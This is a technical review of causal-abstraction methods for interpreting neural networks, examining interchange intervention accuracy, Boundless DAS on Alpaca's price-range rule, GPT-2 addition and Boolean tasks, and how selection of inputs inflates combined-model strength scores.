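2. They built new swaps from the candidate model whose variable is the identity of one input.
3. They trained a second rotation that acts only inside the site, and assigned half of the site's dimensions to that input.
4. They copied this half from the source, left the other half as it was in the base, and checked whether the network answered as if only that one input had changed.

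Copying part of a site's content from one input to another can show whether the site holds both words or only the relation between them. As a constructed example, suppose the base has "dog" in the premise and "poodle" in the hypothesis, and the source has "animal" and "mammal". Neither premise word entails its hypothesis word. If the site holds the two words separately, copying the source's hypothesis word produces "dog" and "mammal", and the answer changes to "entails". If the site holds only the relation, its content is "does not entail" for both inputs, so copying any part of it leaves the answer unchanged.

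For the equality network, the second search scored 50% or 51% at every site size, which is no better than doing nothing. By our own arithmetic, copying the whole relation from the source would also score 50% on these swaps, because a randomly drawn replacement for w makes the first pair differ, while the source's first pair matches half the time. We would therefore expect this result from a site that holds only the relation.

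For BERT, the second search scored 97% or 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a data structure containing two words. They searched for only one word at a time, but if the scores are taken at face value, we can infer that the site also contains the other. Swapping the whole site transfers the source's relation, so the site must contain both words' contributions, and if one half carries one word, the rest must carry the other.

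The evidence for BERT has a weakness. In the example above, the source's own relation differs from the relation between the recombined words. If the two had agreed, a site that held only the relation would also have passed. According to the paper's appendix, the new word had to be more general or more specific than the base's premise word, but the relation inside the source pair could be anything. If the relations agreed in nearly all of the swaps, a site that holds no words could also have scored 97%. A simple control would be to swap the whole entailment site on the same pairs. If that also scored 97%, the second search would have shown nothing about decomposition.

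### Why both sites score 100%

If we accept the paper's reading, the two sites correspond to the two ways of making a coarse model from a detailed one. In BERT, the entailment variable merges two word variables and then merges their values, so that thousands of word pairs become "entails" or "does not entail". Its site consists of both word sites. In the equality network, marginalisation has removed the objects, and the site is where the network stores the result of comparing them. IIA for the coarse variable is 100% in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to distinguish merging from marginalisation.

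The value merge in the coarse model of BERT is permissible because word pairs with the same relation lead to the same answer. However, the model implies that BERT has compared the words by layer 9, but if the site still holds them separately, the comparison comes later. This difference matters when a researcher traces an error. If BERT wrongly answers that one sentence entails another, a site that holds the two words may hold both correctly, and the fault may lie in the later comparison, whereas a site that holds the relation would already contain the wrong value.

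### The same test on a refund policy

Suppose a researcher finds a site for the check variable that passes all 64 swaps in the refund example. The site might hold a single verdict or separate facts about the clauses. To find out which, the researcher looks within the site for a part that carries clause A alone, then does the same for B and C.

The most useful pairs for testing clause A have a base that fails only A and a source that satisfies A but fails at least one other clause. The shop refuses both requests. If the site stores each clause separately, copying the part for A from the source into the base makes every clause satisfied, and the network outputs "approve". If the site stores only the verdict, it holds "refuse" for both inputs, so the network still outputs "refuse" after the copy. For each clause, only three of the 64 ordered pairs meet these conditions (own arithmetic). These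 are the three approvals that the verdict network missed when we tested it on informative pairs.

The three decisive pairs need separate reporting. A failed decomposition scored about 50% on the equality task, but here the verdict neuron scores above 80% on clause A despite failing all three pairs, which a bundle of clause facts would pass.

The search can also partly succeed. For example, a network might first combine "recent" and "unopened" into one fact and keep the price separate. The part for clause C would then pass its test and the parts for A and B would fail, which would support the two-variable model from the escalation example. Repeating the search at later layers is also useful, because a bundle at one layer can become a verdict at the next.

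### What a failed decomposition leaves undecided

Failing to find a variable in a network doesn't mean the network has lost that information. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment and again found scores near 50% for the identity of the first object. They then ran 1.28 million random inputs through their network and found no two with the same hidden state, so each of these states still determined its input. But the network had pushed some states close together. The nearest examples with different relations were about twice as far apart as the nearest examples with the same relations in the input, and about 19 times as far apart in the first hidden layer (calculated here from the paper's distances).

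Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The equality network's states carry information about w, but the failed decomposition suggests that the network doesn't use that information separately after the first layer, at least not in a form that a rotation can isolate.

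A search can also miss an ingredient that is present. In BERT, a search for word identity in 64 dimensions of the whole layer-9 state reached 94%, while a search for 64 dimensions inside the 128-dimensional entailment site reached 97%. The wider search could have found the same 64 dimensions, so it missed a better solution. With 128 dimensions, the gap was five points. The decomposition test also always gave the ingredient half of the site's dimensions, so it might miss an ingredient that needs more.

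The researcher may also have looked for the wrong component variables. The 2025 paper includes a small hand-built network for the equality task, in which each object is 0 or 1. Two neurons are the site of the left relation. One holds the first object minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative values set to zero. Both neurons are zero when the objects match, whether both objects are 0 or both are 1. No swap inside this site could replace the first object alone, so a search there for the first object's identity must fail. Yet the site holds more than the relation, because it also records which object is larger when they differ.

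The refund example has a similar case. Suppose a single neuron counts the failed clauses, and the shop approves when the count is zero. Swapping this neuron gives the same answers as swapping the verdict neuron on every pair, and no part of it carries clause A alone, so the decomposition test would classify the count as a verdict. As long as the shop only approves or refuses, interchange interventions on that neuron can't distinguish a count from a verdict. They could if the network also had to report the number of failed clauses.

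## A price-range instruction in Alpaca: four candidate models of a two-clause rule

The networks in the equality and entailment experiments learned one task during training, whereas a language model given a written policy in its prompt has to apply it immediately. Wu and colleagues tested a short policy of this kind on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

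The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item "costs between" two dollar amounts and no otherwise, and then gave a price. This rule has two clauses, one requiring the price to be above the lower limit and the other requiring it to be below the upper limit. Unlike the refund clauses, they can't both fail, because no price is both too low and too high.

All amounts were random numbers from 0.00 to 9.99. The limits were always between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ranges. Within these bounds, the model answered about 85% of prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues also tried other reasoning tasks, including math, logic and code, on several models of the time, and mostly struggled to find any that the models could do well.

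### Learning the size of a site

DAS needs a fixed number of dimensions for each variable. Alpaca's state at each token has 4,096 dimensions, so trying every possible number would take thousands of searches. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions together with the directions.

After the usual DAS rotation, the method gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1. The intervention takes that share of the dimension from the source and the rest from the base. For variable j and dimension k, the weight is

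$$M_{j,k}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the boundaries b are trainable. The weight is high for dimensions between the two boundaries and low elsewhere. The temperature β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training, which sharpens the edges, and for the final test the weights become exactly 0 or 1. In successful runs each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. In unsuccessful runs the site shrank to nothing.

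Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, one token at a time, from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They also searched the token just before the price as a control, since Alpaca can't compare a price it hasn't processed. Each search used 20,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out test examples, and every swap used a single source. They ran each search with three random seeds and reported the run with the highest IIA.

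### How the four candidate models are related

All four candidate models solve the task perfectly.

- Left and Right Boundary has one true-or-false variable for each limit and answers yes if both are true.
- Left Boundary has a variable only for the lower limit. Its output mechanism compares the price with the upper limit.
- Bracket Identity has one variable that records both limits. Its output mechanism checks whether the price lies between them.
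- Mid-point Distance computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and answers yes if that distance is at most half the range's width. Wu and colleagues aligned only the midpoint.

Left Boundary is Left and Right Boundary with one variable marginalised away, the same operation that produced the one-relation model in the equality task. Bracket Identity merges the two limits rather than the two checks. Its variable can take about 250,000 values (own arithmetic, counting amounts in cents) and does not encode whether the price satisfies either clause. Mid-point Distance divides the computation differently, and merging or marginalising the two checks would not produce it.

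The experiment compares four models that place the intermediate step at different points in the calculation. None of them has a check variable for "the price is within the range", which would be as trivial here as it was for the refund policy. The experiment therefore doesn't compare one check variable with two clause variables.

A swap from the paper's appendix shows how Left Boundary differs from a model that stores only the final answer. The base has limits of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50. The source has limits of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. Both answers are "no", but the source's price is above its lower limit and the base's price is below its upper limit. Copying the lower-limit check from the source should therefore change the base's answer to "yes". If the site held only the final answer, the swap would replace one "no" with another and the answer would not change.

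In the reverse swap, we copy the lower-limit check from the $1.50 prompt into the $9.50 prompt. The network should then represent the price as both too low and too high, a combination no prompt could produce. The predicted answer is still no.

### The scores and their floors

For each candidate model, the table gives the highest IIA found at any layer and token searched, and the approximate floor that Wu and colleagues obtained with random directions. The last column gives the rescaled score, calculated for this report as in the refund example, with Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85 as the ceiling.

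| Candidate model | Aligned variables | Highest IIA | Random-direction floor | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Lower-limit check | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and Right Boundary | Both checks | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Bracket Identity | Pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mid-point Distance | Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

We can estimate from each floor how often a swap should change the answer. Suppose swapping random directions never changes Alpaca's answer, and a share q of the swaps should change it. Alpaca agrees with the candidate model when it answers the base correctly and the swap should not change the answer, or when it answers the base incorrectly and the swap should. The floor is therefore 0.85(1 − q) + 0.15q. A floor of 0.50 implies that half the swaps should change the answer, and a floor of 0.60 implies about 36% (own arithmetic).

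On the raw scores, Bracket Identity is 14 points behind Left and Right Boundary. After rescaling, it has less than half the score.

The 0.90 for Left Boundary is also too high for a site that holds only the final answer. In a network that made no mistakes, such a site would fail about 30% of the Left Boundary swaps, whether a third or half of the pairs were informative (my calculation from the ranges of prices and limits). So Alpaca probably has a state for the lower-limit check that is separate from its final answer.

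### Why a rescaled score can exceed 1

Alpaca answers 15% of ordinary prompts incorrectly, but a swap can correct some of these mistakes. For example, Alpaca may wrongly treat a price just above the lower limit as too low. If the source's price is far above its own lower limit, the copied state may represent "high enough" much more clearly, so Alpaca gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues similarly explain that an intervention sometimes puts the model in a better state. Taking the best result across layers, tokens and seeds also raises the score, while the ceiling is an average over ordinary prompts.

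A rescaled score above 1 therefore doesn't rule out substantial errors. When Wu and colleagues used only inputs that Alpaca answers correctly, the IIA for Left and Right Boundary rose from 0.86 to 0.88, so 12% of the swaps still failed. The ceiling rose from 0.85 to 1, which lowers the rescaled score from 1.03 to 0.76 if the floor stays at 0.50 (own arithmetic).

They also tested 1,000 examples that Alpaca answers incorrectly, and the IIA was 0.71. They compare this with a task accuracy of zero on the same examples and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. Zero is too low a baseline because there are only two answers. Even if a swap has no effect on Alpaca, its wrong answer matches the candidate model's whenever the swap changes the candidate model's answer, which would be about half the time if these swaps resemble the others. The 0.71 still suggests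 some shared mechanism, but it is only about 20 points above that baseline.

### One check or two

Left Boundary scored four points higher than Left and Right Boundary. Wu and colleagues conclude that aligning several variables at once is harder, because scores were slightly lower at several positions. The two-variable search has to find directions for both checks, and Wu and colleagues gave each check the same number of dimensions for simplicity. Its swaps also test the upper limit, which Left Boundary leaves to the output mechanism. If half of the swaps replaced the lower-limit check and succeeded 90% of the time, the other half would have succeeded 82% of the time (own arithmetic). The pooled score of 0.86 doesn't show whether the loss was on the upper limit or spread over both.

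The four-point gap is weak evidence that Alpaca follows the smaller model more closely. With 1,000 test examples, random variation in the test pairs would usually produce a smaller gap. But the searches also vary, and choosing the best of three seeds hides how much. In the equality task, a search missed an alignment that would have raised its score by eight points or more, so a four-point gap could easily come from the search. The two models are also compatible, since a network with separate checks for both limits satisfies both models.

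The gap between the boundary models and the other two is much larger. Left and Right Boundary has two variables but scored far better than Bracket Identity, which has one, so a model with fewer variables does not always score higher. Merging variables helps the score only if the network uses the merged variable at the site where the researcher swaps it.

That last condition limits what the low scores for Bracket Identity and Mid-point Distance show. Alpaca processes both limits before the price, and a swap at the price or later leaves them in their original tokens, where later tokens can still draw on them directly. Alpaca must use the limits somehow, since they change from prompt to prompt, but the search didn't include the tokens that state them. The scores suggest that Alpaca doesn't carry the range forward as a single replaceable state from the price onward, but they leave open whether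 it ever represents the range as a unit.

A fairer test would replace the states of the rule itself. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes such interventions on rules like "if A, then B". The researchers change the rule's consequent by intervention, then question the model to see whether it reasons with the altered rule. The equivalent test for Alpaca would copy the states of "between 3.50 and 8.50" into a prompt with other limits and check whether the answer follows the copied range.

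### Transfer to new prompts

The two boundary models consistently scored high around layer 10 at tokens shortly after the price, where Left and Right Boundary reached 0.83 with learned directions and 0.53 with random ones. Scores fell over the next few tokens, then rose again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca completes the comparisons near the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

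They then tested whether the learned directions still worked when the prompt changed. They trained a Left Boundary alignment on prompts that all used the range $5.49 to $8.49, and evaluated it on the range $2.51 to $5.51. A price of $4 is too low for the first range but acceptable for the second. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, almost identical to task accuracy on each. The directions therefore seem to encode the result of the comparison rather than something tied to particular prices.

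The other transfer tests used the Left and Right Boundary model. Adding an irrelevant sentence before the instruction, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams", reduced IIA from 0.86 to 0.83, with task accuracy at 0.84. Asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" also gave an IIA of 0.83. With the new answer words, the alignment got worse mainly in the last layers at the final token, where Alpaca has probably begun to combine the boundary checks with the word it is about to output.

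These tests make overfitting less likely, particularly since alignments found in a randomly initialised LLaMA scored 0% on them. They support the claim that Alpaca has reusable checks, but they cover only the boundary models, so they add nothing to the comparison with Bracket Identity and Mid-point Distance.

### Later studies of written rules

No published study appears to have compared a single check variable with one variable per clause on a longer written policy. The four tasks in *MIB* cover identifying an indirect object, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and none includes a written policy. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine parts of the problem in newer models.

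The closest follow-up, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), uses the same price rule with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 96% of the prompts correctly. It reuses the two-check model from the earlier work without testing alternatives. The lower-limit check worked best in layers 8–10 and the upper-limit check in layers 11–12, both at the whole-dollar part of the price. The different layers suggest that Llama makes the comparisons one after the other.

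Huang and colleagues also observed that the model may take a shortcut, answering "no" without checking the upper limit if the price is below the lower limit. The candidate model would then need an arrow from the first check to the second, because the second happens only if the price passes the first. Most swaps wouldn't reveal this, since a price that fails the first check gets a "no" regardless of the second.

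Pairing a base whose price is above the upper limit with a source whose price is below the lower limit could reveal whether the network skips the upper-limit check when the price is too low. The source's price is under its upper limit, so the original candidate model predicts that copying the upper-limit check from the source will change the base's answer to yes. If the network skipped that check on the source, the copied state contains no result, and the answer may stay no. An average over all pairs could hide these failures. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also criticises IIA for taking only the output from the candidate model.

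Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict when the model would answer incorrectly. For each new prompt, they copied the state at each check's site into prompts that the model had answered correctly, and recorded how often the output was what a correct check would produce. They measured success with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of right and wrong answers. On ordinary prompts, their method scored 0.91, while a classifier trained on the state at the last token scored 0.96. When they changed the currency symbol, their method fell only to 0.86, while the classifier fell to 0.63. Locating the separate clause checks therefore helped with prediction on unfamiliar prompts. They did not try the same prediction with a single check variable.

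Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied a one-clause rule that outputs "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. They asked whether a model separates the condition from the choice of answer word. To test this, they copied the last token's whole state, layer by layer, from prompts that paired the condition with the other answer word. For example, in a prompt with the answer words reversed, the number 7 satisfies the condition but the right answer is "cat". If copying the state from that prompt into the original one leaves the answer at "dog", the state carries the condition; if the answer becomes "cat", the state carries the answer word.

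In the language model Gemma-3-4B, copied states carried the condition up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 met the criterion that Thavarasa and Sukumar had set in advance for a separate condition. The exception scored 0.57 against a threshold of 0.6. This agrees with the Alpaca result, in which the checks still held with new answer words everywhere except near the output.

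Splitting off the choice of answer word as a second variable was much less successful. In all three models, a DAS search found directions that switched between "dog" and "cat" with an IIA of 1.00 on held-out items, but the same directions had almost no effect on a new pair of words, "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, training on two word pairs together gave 1.00 on both, but 0.01 or less on "fox" and "owl". The second variable was therefore tied to particular words, although a candidate model with separate variables for the condition and the choice of word would have looked perfect if tested only on the original pair.

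Eligibility decisions are closer to real policies, but their criteria are harder to write down. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, profiles of university and job applicants with qualifications such as grades, experience and references. They looked for a single variable, the race that an applicant's name suggested. They did not model the qualifications as clauses because they would have had to invent thresholds.

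Instead, they used the language model itself to predict the result of each swap. They ran it on a profile with the base's qualifications and the source's name, then checked whether swapping the race directions produced the same decision. A researcher could test one clause of a policy this way without specifying how the model handles the others. The test sets were balanced between decisions that should change and decisions that should not. The highest IIA was 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring in Gemma, and 72% in LLaMA.

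The Gemma result depended on the layout of the prompt. When Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the directions they had learned did no better than random ones. The Alpaca result held when Wu and colleagues added a sentence and changed the answer words, but they did not test a comparable change of layout.

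## Adding three numbers in GPT-2: the model that always passes and the measure of strength

None of the four candidate models for Alpaca had a variable equal to the final answer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) compared seven candidate models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and the one with such a variable scored highest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes.

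Each candidate model has a single intermediate variable, which holds one of the inputs, the sum of two of them, or the full sum. The output mechanism does the remaining addition. All seven models give the same answer on ordinary inputs, but they predict different outputs when the variable's value is swapped in from another input. In this constructed example, the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 5.

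| Variable | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 5 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 14 | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X + Z | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 | 17 |

The task has 28 possible answers, so a swap that changes nothing rarely matches the prediction by chance. The floor is 10% for a single input, 6.7% for a sum of two and 5.5% for the full sum (my arithmetic). An IIA of 80% would mean much more here than for one clause of the refund policy, where the floor was 87.5%.

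### The scores by layer

Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS at every layer. GPT-2 reads each problem as six tokens with 768 dimensions each, and the search could draw on all of them. They tried sites of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions and found stable results across the three sizes. With 256 dimensions, the scores followed this pattern:

- Up to about layer 4, the models that hold X, Y or Z alone score high, so GPT-2 still keeps the three numbers separate.
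- Between layers 4 and 11, the scores change gradually. The models for X + Y and for Z do better than the other partial models, but neither is fully accurate.
- At layer 11, only the full-sum model passes.
- The full-sum model scores 100% at every layer.

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that X + Y does better than the other pairs because of token order. In GPT-2, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so at Y the model can use X but not Z. The two leading models are also compatible, because a layer that held X + Y in one place and Z in another would satisfy both.

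A high score for X + Y is evidence that GPT-2 has added the two numbers only where the scores for X and Y alone have fallen. While GPT-2 still represents the numbers separately, their two sites together can score well as a site for the sum, just as the two word sites in BERT together scored well as a site for entailment.

### Why the full-sum model always passes

The same reasoning explains the perfect score of the full-sum model. Its site can contain all three numbers in an early layer, X + Y and Z in a middle layer, and the finished total in a late layer. In each case, the swap gives GPT-2 enough information to produce the source's answer (17 in the example above), which the full-sum model also predicts. The score is 100% before, during and after the addition, so it doesn't show how GPT-2 forms the sum.

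Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. They conclude from its score only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry the whole effect of the inputs on the answer. If the site were the entire layer, as in the merged conjunction network, the score would not support even that conclusion.

The refund policy's check variable also equals the output, so it will pass at every layer where the site is large enough, even layers where the network has not yet evaluated any clause. A researcher who assumed that the network computes its output at the first passing layer might conclude that this happens at layer 1.

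The check variable can be distinguished from the final answer if the answer also depends on something else. Suppose half the prompts ask for "yes" when a request meets the policy, and half ask for "yes" when it doesn't. A site that holds only the final answer fails whenever base and source have opposite instructions, so it scores 50%, while a site that holds the result of the check scores 100% (own arithmetic). A site that holds all the clause values would also score 100%, so the researcher would still need to search within it.

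### Different candidate models for different inputs

The partial scores in the middle layers are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the candidate model might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account of the network. Geiger and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. They took 1,000 sentence pairs, linked two of them if the swap worked in both directions, and searched for the largest group whose members were all linked to each other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap excludes an input from the group.

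They propose a combined model instead. It divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group to one candidate model. On a given input, only the assigned model's variable has a value. In their illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and follows the trivial model when X is larger.

A combined model can describe networks that no single candidate model fits. For example, Llama may have skipped the upper-limit check when a price was already too low. A combined model could then assign those prices to a model with one check and all other prices to a model with two.

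Assigning inputs to the trivial model raises the IIA at no risk, so Pîslar and colleagues also measure how many inputs a combined model leaves to it. They define strength as

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of all inputs}}.$$

The illustration above has a strength of 60%, because X is larger than 6 on 40% of inputs (own arithmetic). Strength is zero and IIA is 100% if every input goes to the trivial model, while strength is 100% if every input goes to the model for X + Y, and the IIA is then that model's own IIA. To trace the trade-off between these extremes, the researcher sets a minimum IIA and looks for the assignment with the greatest strength that meets it.

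### How the procedure assigns inputs

The search uses the sites that DAS has already found for the separate candidate models.

1. For each candidate model, the researcher draws an evaluation graph with one point per input. Every pair of inputs allows two swaps, one in each direction. The line between them has weight 1 if both succeed, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if neither does. The average weight over all pairs is the model's IIA.
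2. The researcher ranks the inputs by the total weight of their lines and adds them to a group in that order, leaving out any input that would pull the group's average below the required IIA.
3. The candidate model with the largest group receives those inputs. The procedure then repeats with the inputs that remain, and any that no model can take go to the trivial model.

Pîslar and colleagues work through a case with eight inputs, two candidate models and a required IIA of 0.4. On the full set of inputs, the weights in the first model's graph add up to 8 over 28 pairs, an average of 0.29, so the model fails the requirement. The procedure then considers the inputs in order of weight (1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8, 6), accepting 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2 and rejecting 3, 8 and 6. The average weight among the five accepted inputs is 0.45. The other three could go to the second model, but no lines connect them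 in its graph, so they go to the trivial model. The result is a strength of five in eight, or 62.5%, at an IIA of 0.45.

### Strength at different levels of required accuracy

For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues applied the procedure to layer 7 with required IIAs of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%. At 90% and above, combined models covered more inputs than their parts did separately. This was true of X + Y combined with X or with Y, and of Z combined with Y + Z or with X + Z. Combining all the candidate models produced the strongest model. The differences disappeared at 80%.

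The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not True and False)". Each expression joins two truth values with "and" or "or", and a negation may precede the first value, the second value or the whole bracket. These six binary choices give 64 possible inputs, and GPT-2 again learned to answer all of them correctly.

One natural way to evaluate such an expression is to work out the bracket and then apply the outer negation. The other is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer negation inside, so that "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)". Pîslar and colleagues wrote a one-variable candidate model for each of the six choices and for each intermediate result of either method. They studied layer 10, where the models' scores began to differ.

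At a required IIA of 100%, no single model in the reported comparisons covered more than 50% of the inputs. Combining a model for the first value after its own negation with a model for either the original value or the negation itself covered 75%. Combining the model for the first value's negation with a De Morgan model, whose variable is the first value after both its own negation and the outer one, covered 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs.

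### Strength does not depend on the number of variables

Strength can be used to detect the trivial model, which scores zero however high its IIA is. The refund policy's check-variable model would therefore have a strength of zero. But strength counts inputs, so it can't rank models with one, two and three variables. On the clause network, the model with three clause variables has a strength and an IIA of 100%. Two other models have the same scores. One has a variable for clause A alone and leaves the other two clauses to the output mechanism, and the other has one variable for "recent and unopened" and another for the price.

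The measure of strength doesn't penalize extra variables, though other measures of complexity do. This didn't affect how Pîslar and colleagues ranked single models, which all have one variable, but it matters when they compare single models with combined ones. A combined model contains the variables of all its parts, and each additional part gives the procedure another chance to assign inputs that didn't fit the other parts. The gain in strength therefore comes partly from greater flexibility.

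Strength also treats every non-trivial model as equally informative. In layers 1 to 4, the model for X alone has high IIA, so its strength would also be high. That IIA shows that GPT-2 still keeps X separate, but the model does all the addition in its output mechanism, so it tells us no more about how GPT-2 adds than the trivial model does.

Another limitation is that the procedure calculates IIA only from pairs within the same group. If the base belongs to the X + Y group and the source to the Y + Z group, the source has no X + Y value to copy, so the combined model makes no usable prediction. In the three-part illustration, 66% of random pairs span two groups (own arithmetic) and so go untested. Merging the two variables of the conjunction network raised its score in a similar way, by removing the swaps that had failed.

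### Selecting inputs after seeing the results

The procedure selects inputs because their swaps succeeded, then computes the success rate on the same swaps. This inflates the success rate by an amount that depends on how the failures are distributed.

If one swap in ten failed at random, independently of the others, the largest group without any failures among 1,000 inputs would contain about 40, or 4% (own estimate). A perfect group of several hundred inputs in the addition task would therefore be hard to explain as a lucky selection from random results.

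Systematic failures are more serious. In the refund example, suppose a researcher aligns clause A with a neuron that has no influence on the answer. Six of the eight possible requests fail clause B or clause C, so changing clause A should never change their answer. Every swap among these six therefore succeeds, which gives the group an IIA of 100%. The other two requests satisfy both B and C. If the researcher aligns clause B with another neuron that has no influence, swaps between these two requests also succeed, because B is true in both and the answer should not change. The combined model then has a strength of 100% at an IIA of 100%, although neither neuron affects the answer (own arithmetic).

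The Boolean task has the same weakness. On 32 of the 64 inputs, the second value alone determines the value of the bracket, as in "... and False". Changing the first value or its negation on these inputs should have no effect, so a site with no influence on the answer passes every swap among them. On the other 32 inputs, the first value determines the answer, and the De Morgan variable always equals that answer. A site that holds only the final answer therefore passes every swap of that variable among those inputs.

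The table compares the reported results with what the procedure would find if the sites carried no information about the proposed variables beyond the final answer. Each figure is the share of inputs covered at an IIA of 100%. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Combined variables | Reported | Neither site has any effect | First site has no effect, second holds only the answer |
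|---|---|---|---|
| First negation; first value after its own negation | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| First negation; first value after both negations | 88% | 75% | 100% |

A single site with no effect also covers 50%, as much as any of the single models, so the reported strengths are not evidence that layer 10 holds the proposed variables. The sites that DAS found probably carry some relevant information, because every model covered all 64 inputs at a required IIA of 80%, while a site with no effect on these variables would average about 75% over all pairs (own arithmetic). But that evidence comes from the ordinary IIA before any selection.

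The addition task is much less vulnerable. A site with no effect can form a perfect group only from inputs that share the same value of its variable, which make up at most 10% of all inputs, so two such sites would cover no more than 20%.

The two tasks also differ in how much the evaluation could have overlapped with DAS's training data. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues trained each alignment on 256,000 examples. There are a million ordered pairs of inputs, so training covered at most about a quarter of them. For the Boolean task they used 4,096 examples, exactly the number of ordered pairs of its 64 inputs, and they describe no separate test set. Training may therefore have included every swap in the evaluation graph.

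A filter can raise a score even if it doesn't use the measured result. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when a language model's written reasoning is judged only where its final answer is correct. With this filter, GLM-5.3's faithfulness score rose from 0.507 to 0.581. The same filter would remove nothing in the GPT-2 experiments, where every answer is correct, but selecting inputs by whether their swaps succeed directly affects the reported score.

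Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends that researchers state which population of inputs and interventions a score describes before they estimate it. They can still test likely failures more often if they weight the results to match that population. For a combined model, they would fix the groups by a rule, such as "X is at most 3", and then test the rule on new pairs. With 1,000 randomly drawn pairs, Asiaee's simplest interval would put the true IIA within 4.3 points of the measured one at 95% confidence (own arithmetic).

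The greedy procedure lists the inputs in a group but gives no rule for assigning new ones. Li and colleagues, who also use such groups to discover missing variables, train a classifier to predict the group of an unseen input. The Boolean task has only 64 inputs, so a researcher would have to set some aside before the search began. Running the same procedure on sites that do nothing, and on sites that hold only the answer, would also give strength its own baseline.

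## Splitting an output variable in a logic task: what a middling score conceals

The strength measure of Pîslar and colleagues counts how many inputs a candidate model explains. Li and colleagues also group inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, but they look for what the inputs in a group have in common, which can point to a variable that the candidate model lacks.

### The trivial model at an early token

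The simplest experiment by Li and colleagues is a logic task on six symbols, t0 to t5. The answer is true when (o1 and o2) or o3 is true, where o1 means that t2 and t4 differ, o2 that t0 and t5 differ, and o3 that t1 and t3 match. Each prompt contains five solved examples followed by a new sequence. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on prompts in which each of the three conditions holds about half the time. The model answered 99.7% of test prompts correctly, and they discarded the ones it got wrong.

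The first candidate model was deliberately too coarse. It was a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable was the answer itself, o5. In the addition task, the trivial model passed at every layer because the search could use all six tokens of the problem. Here the search was limited to a single direction at one token at a time, so the trivial model could fail.

DAS found a nearly perfect site for o5 at the end of the prompt and an earlier one, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. The do-nothing floor for o5 is 0.53 (own arithmetic), so the earlier site clearly carries relevant information. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the site holds a noisy version of the answer or an exact version of something else.

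### What a site that holds one clause would score

Suppose the site carries only o3, and o1, o2 and o3 are independent and each true half the time. After a swap, the network combines the source's o3 with the base's o1 and o2, while the candidate model predicts the source's answer. If o3 is true in the source, both outputs are "true". If it is false, they agree only when the conjunction "o1 and o2" has the same value in base and source, which happens 10 times in 16. So (own calculation)

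$$\mathrm{IIA}(o5)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10}{16}=\tfrac{13}{16}=81.25\%.$$

This is close to the reported 0.78. A coarse verdict can therefore score about 80% at a site that holds a single clause. In the refund policy, the check variable also scores 81.25% when we align it with the clause network's price neuron.

The prompt's layout suggests that position 77 can't hold more than o3. If every symbol, comma, label and line break is one token, I infer from the template that the five examples fill positions 0 to 69 and that position 77 is the comma after t3. Because t4 and t5 come later, GPT-2 can't compute o1 or o2 at that position. A separate search by Li and colleagues also located o3 at this position and layer.

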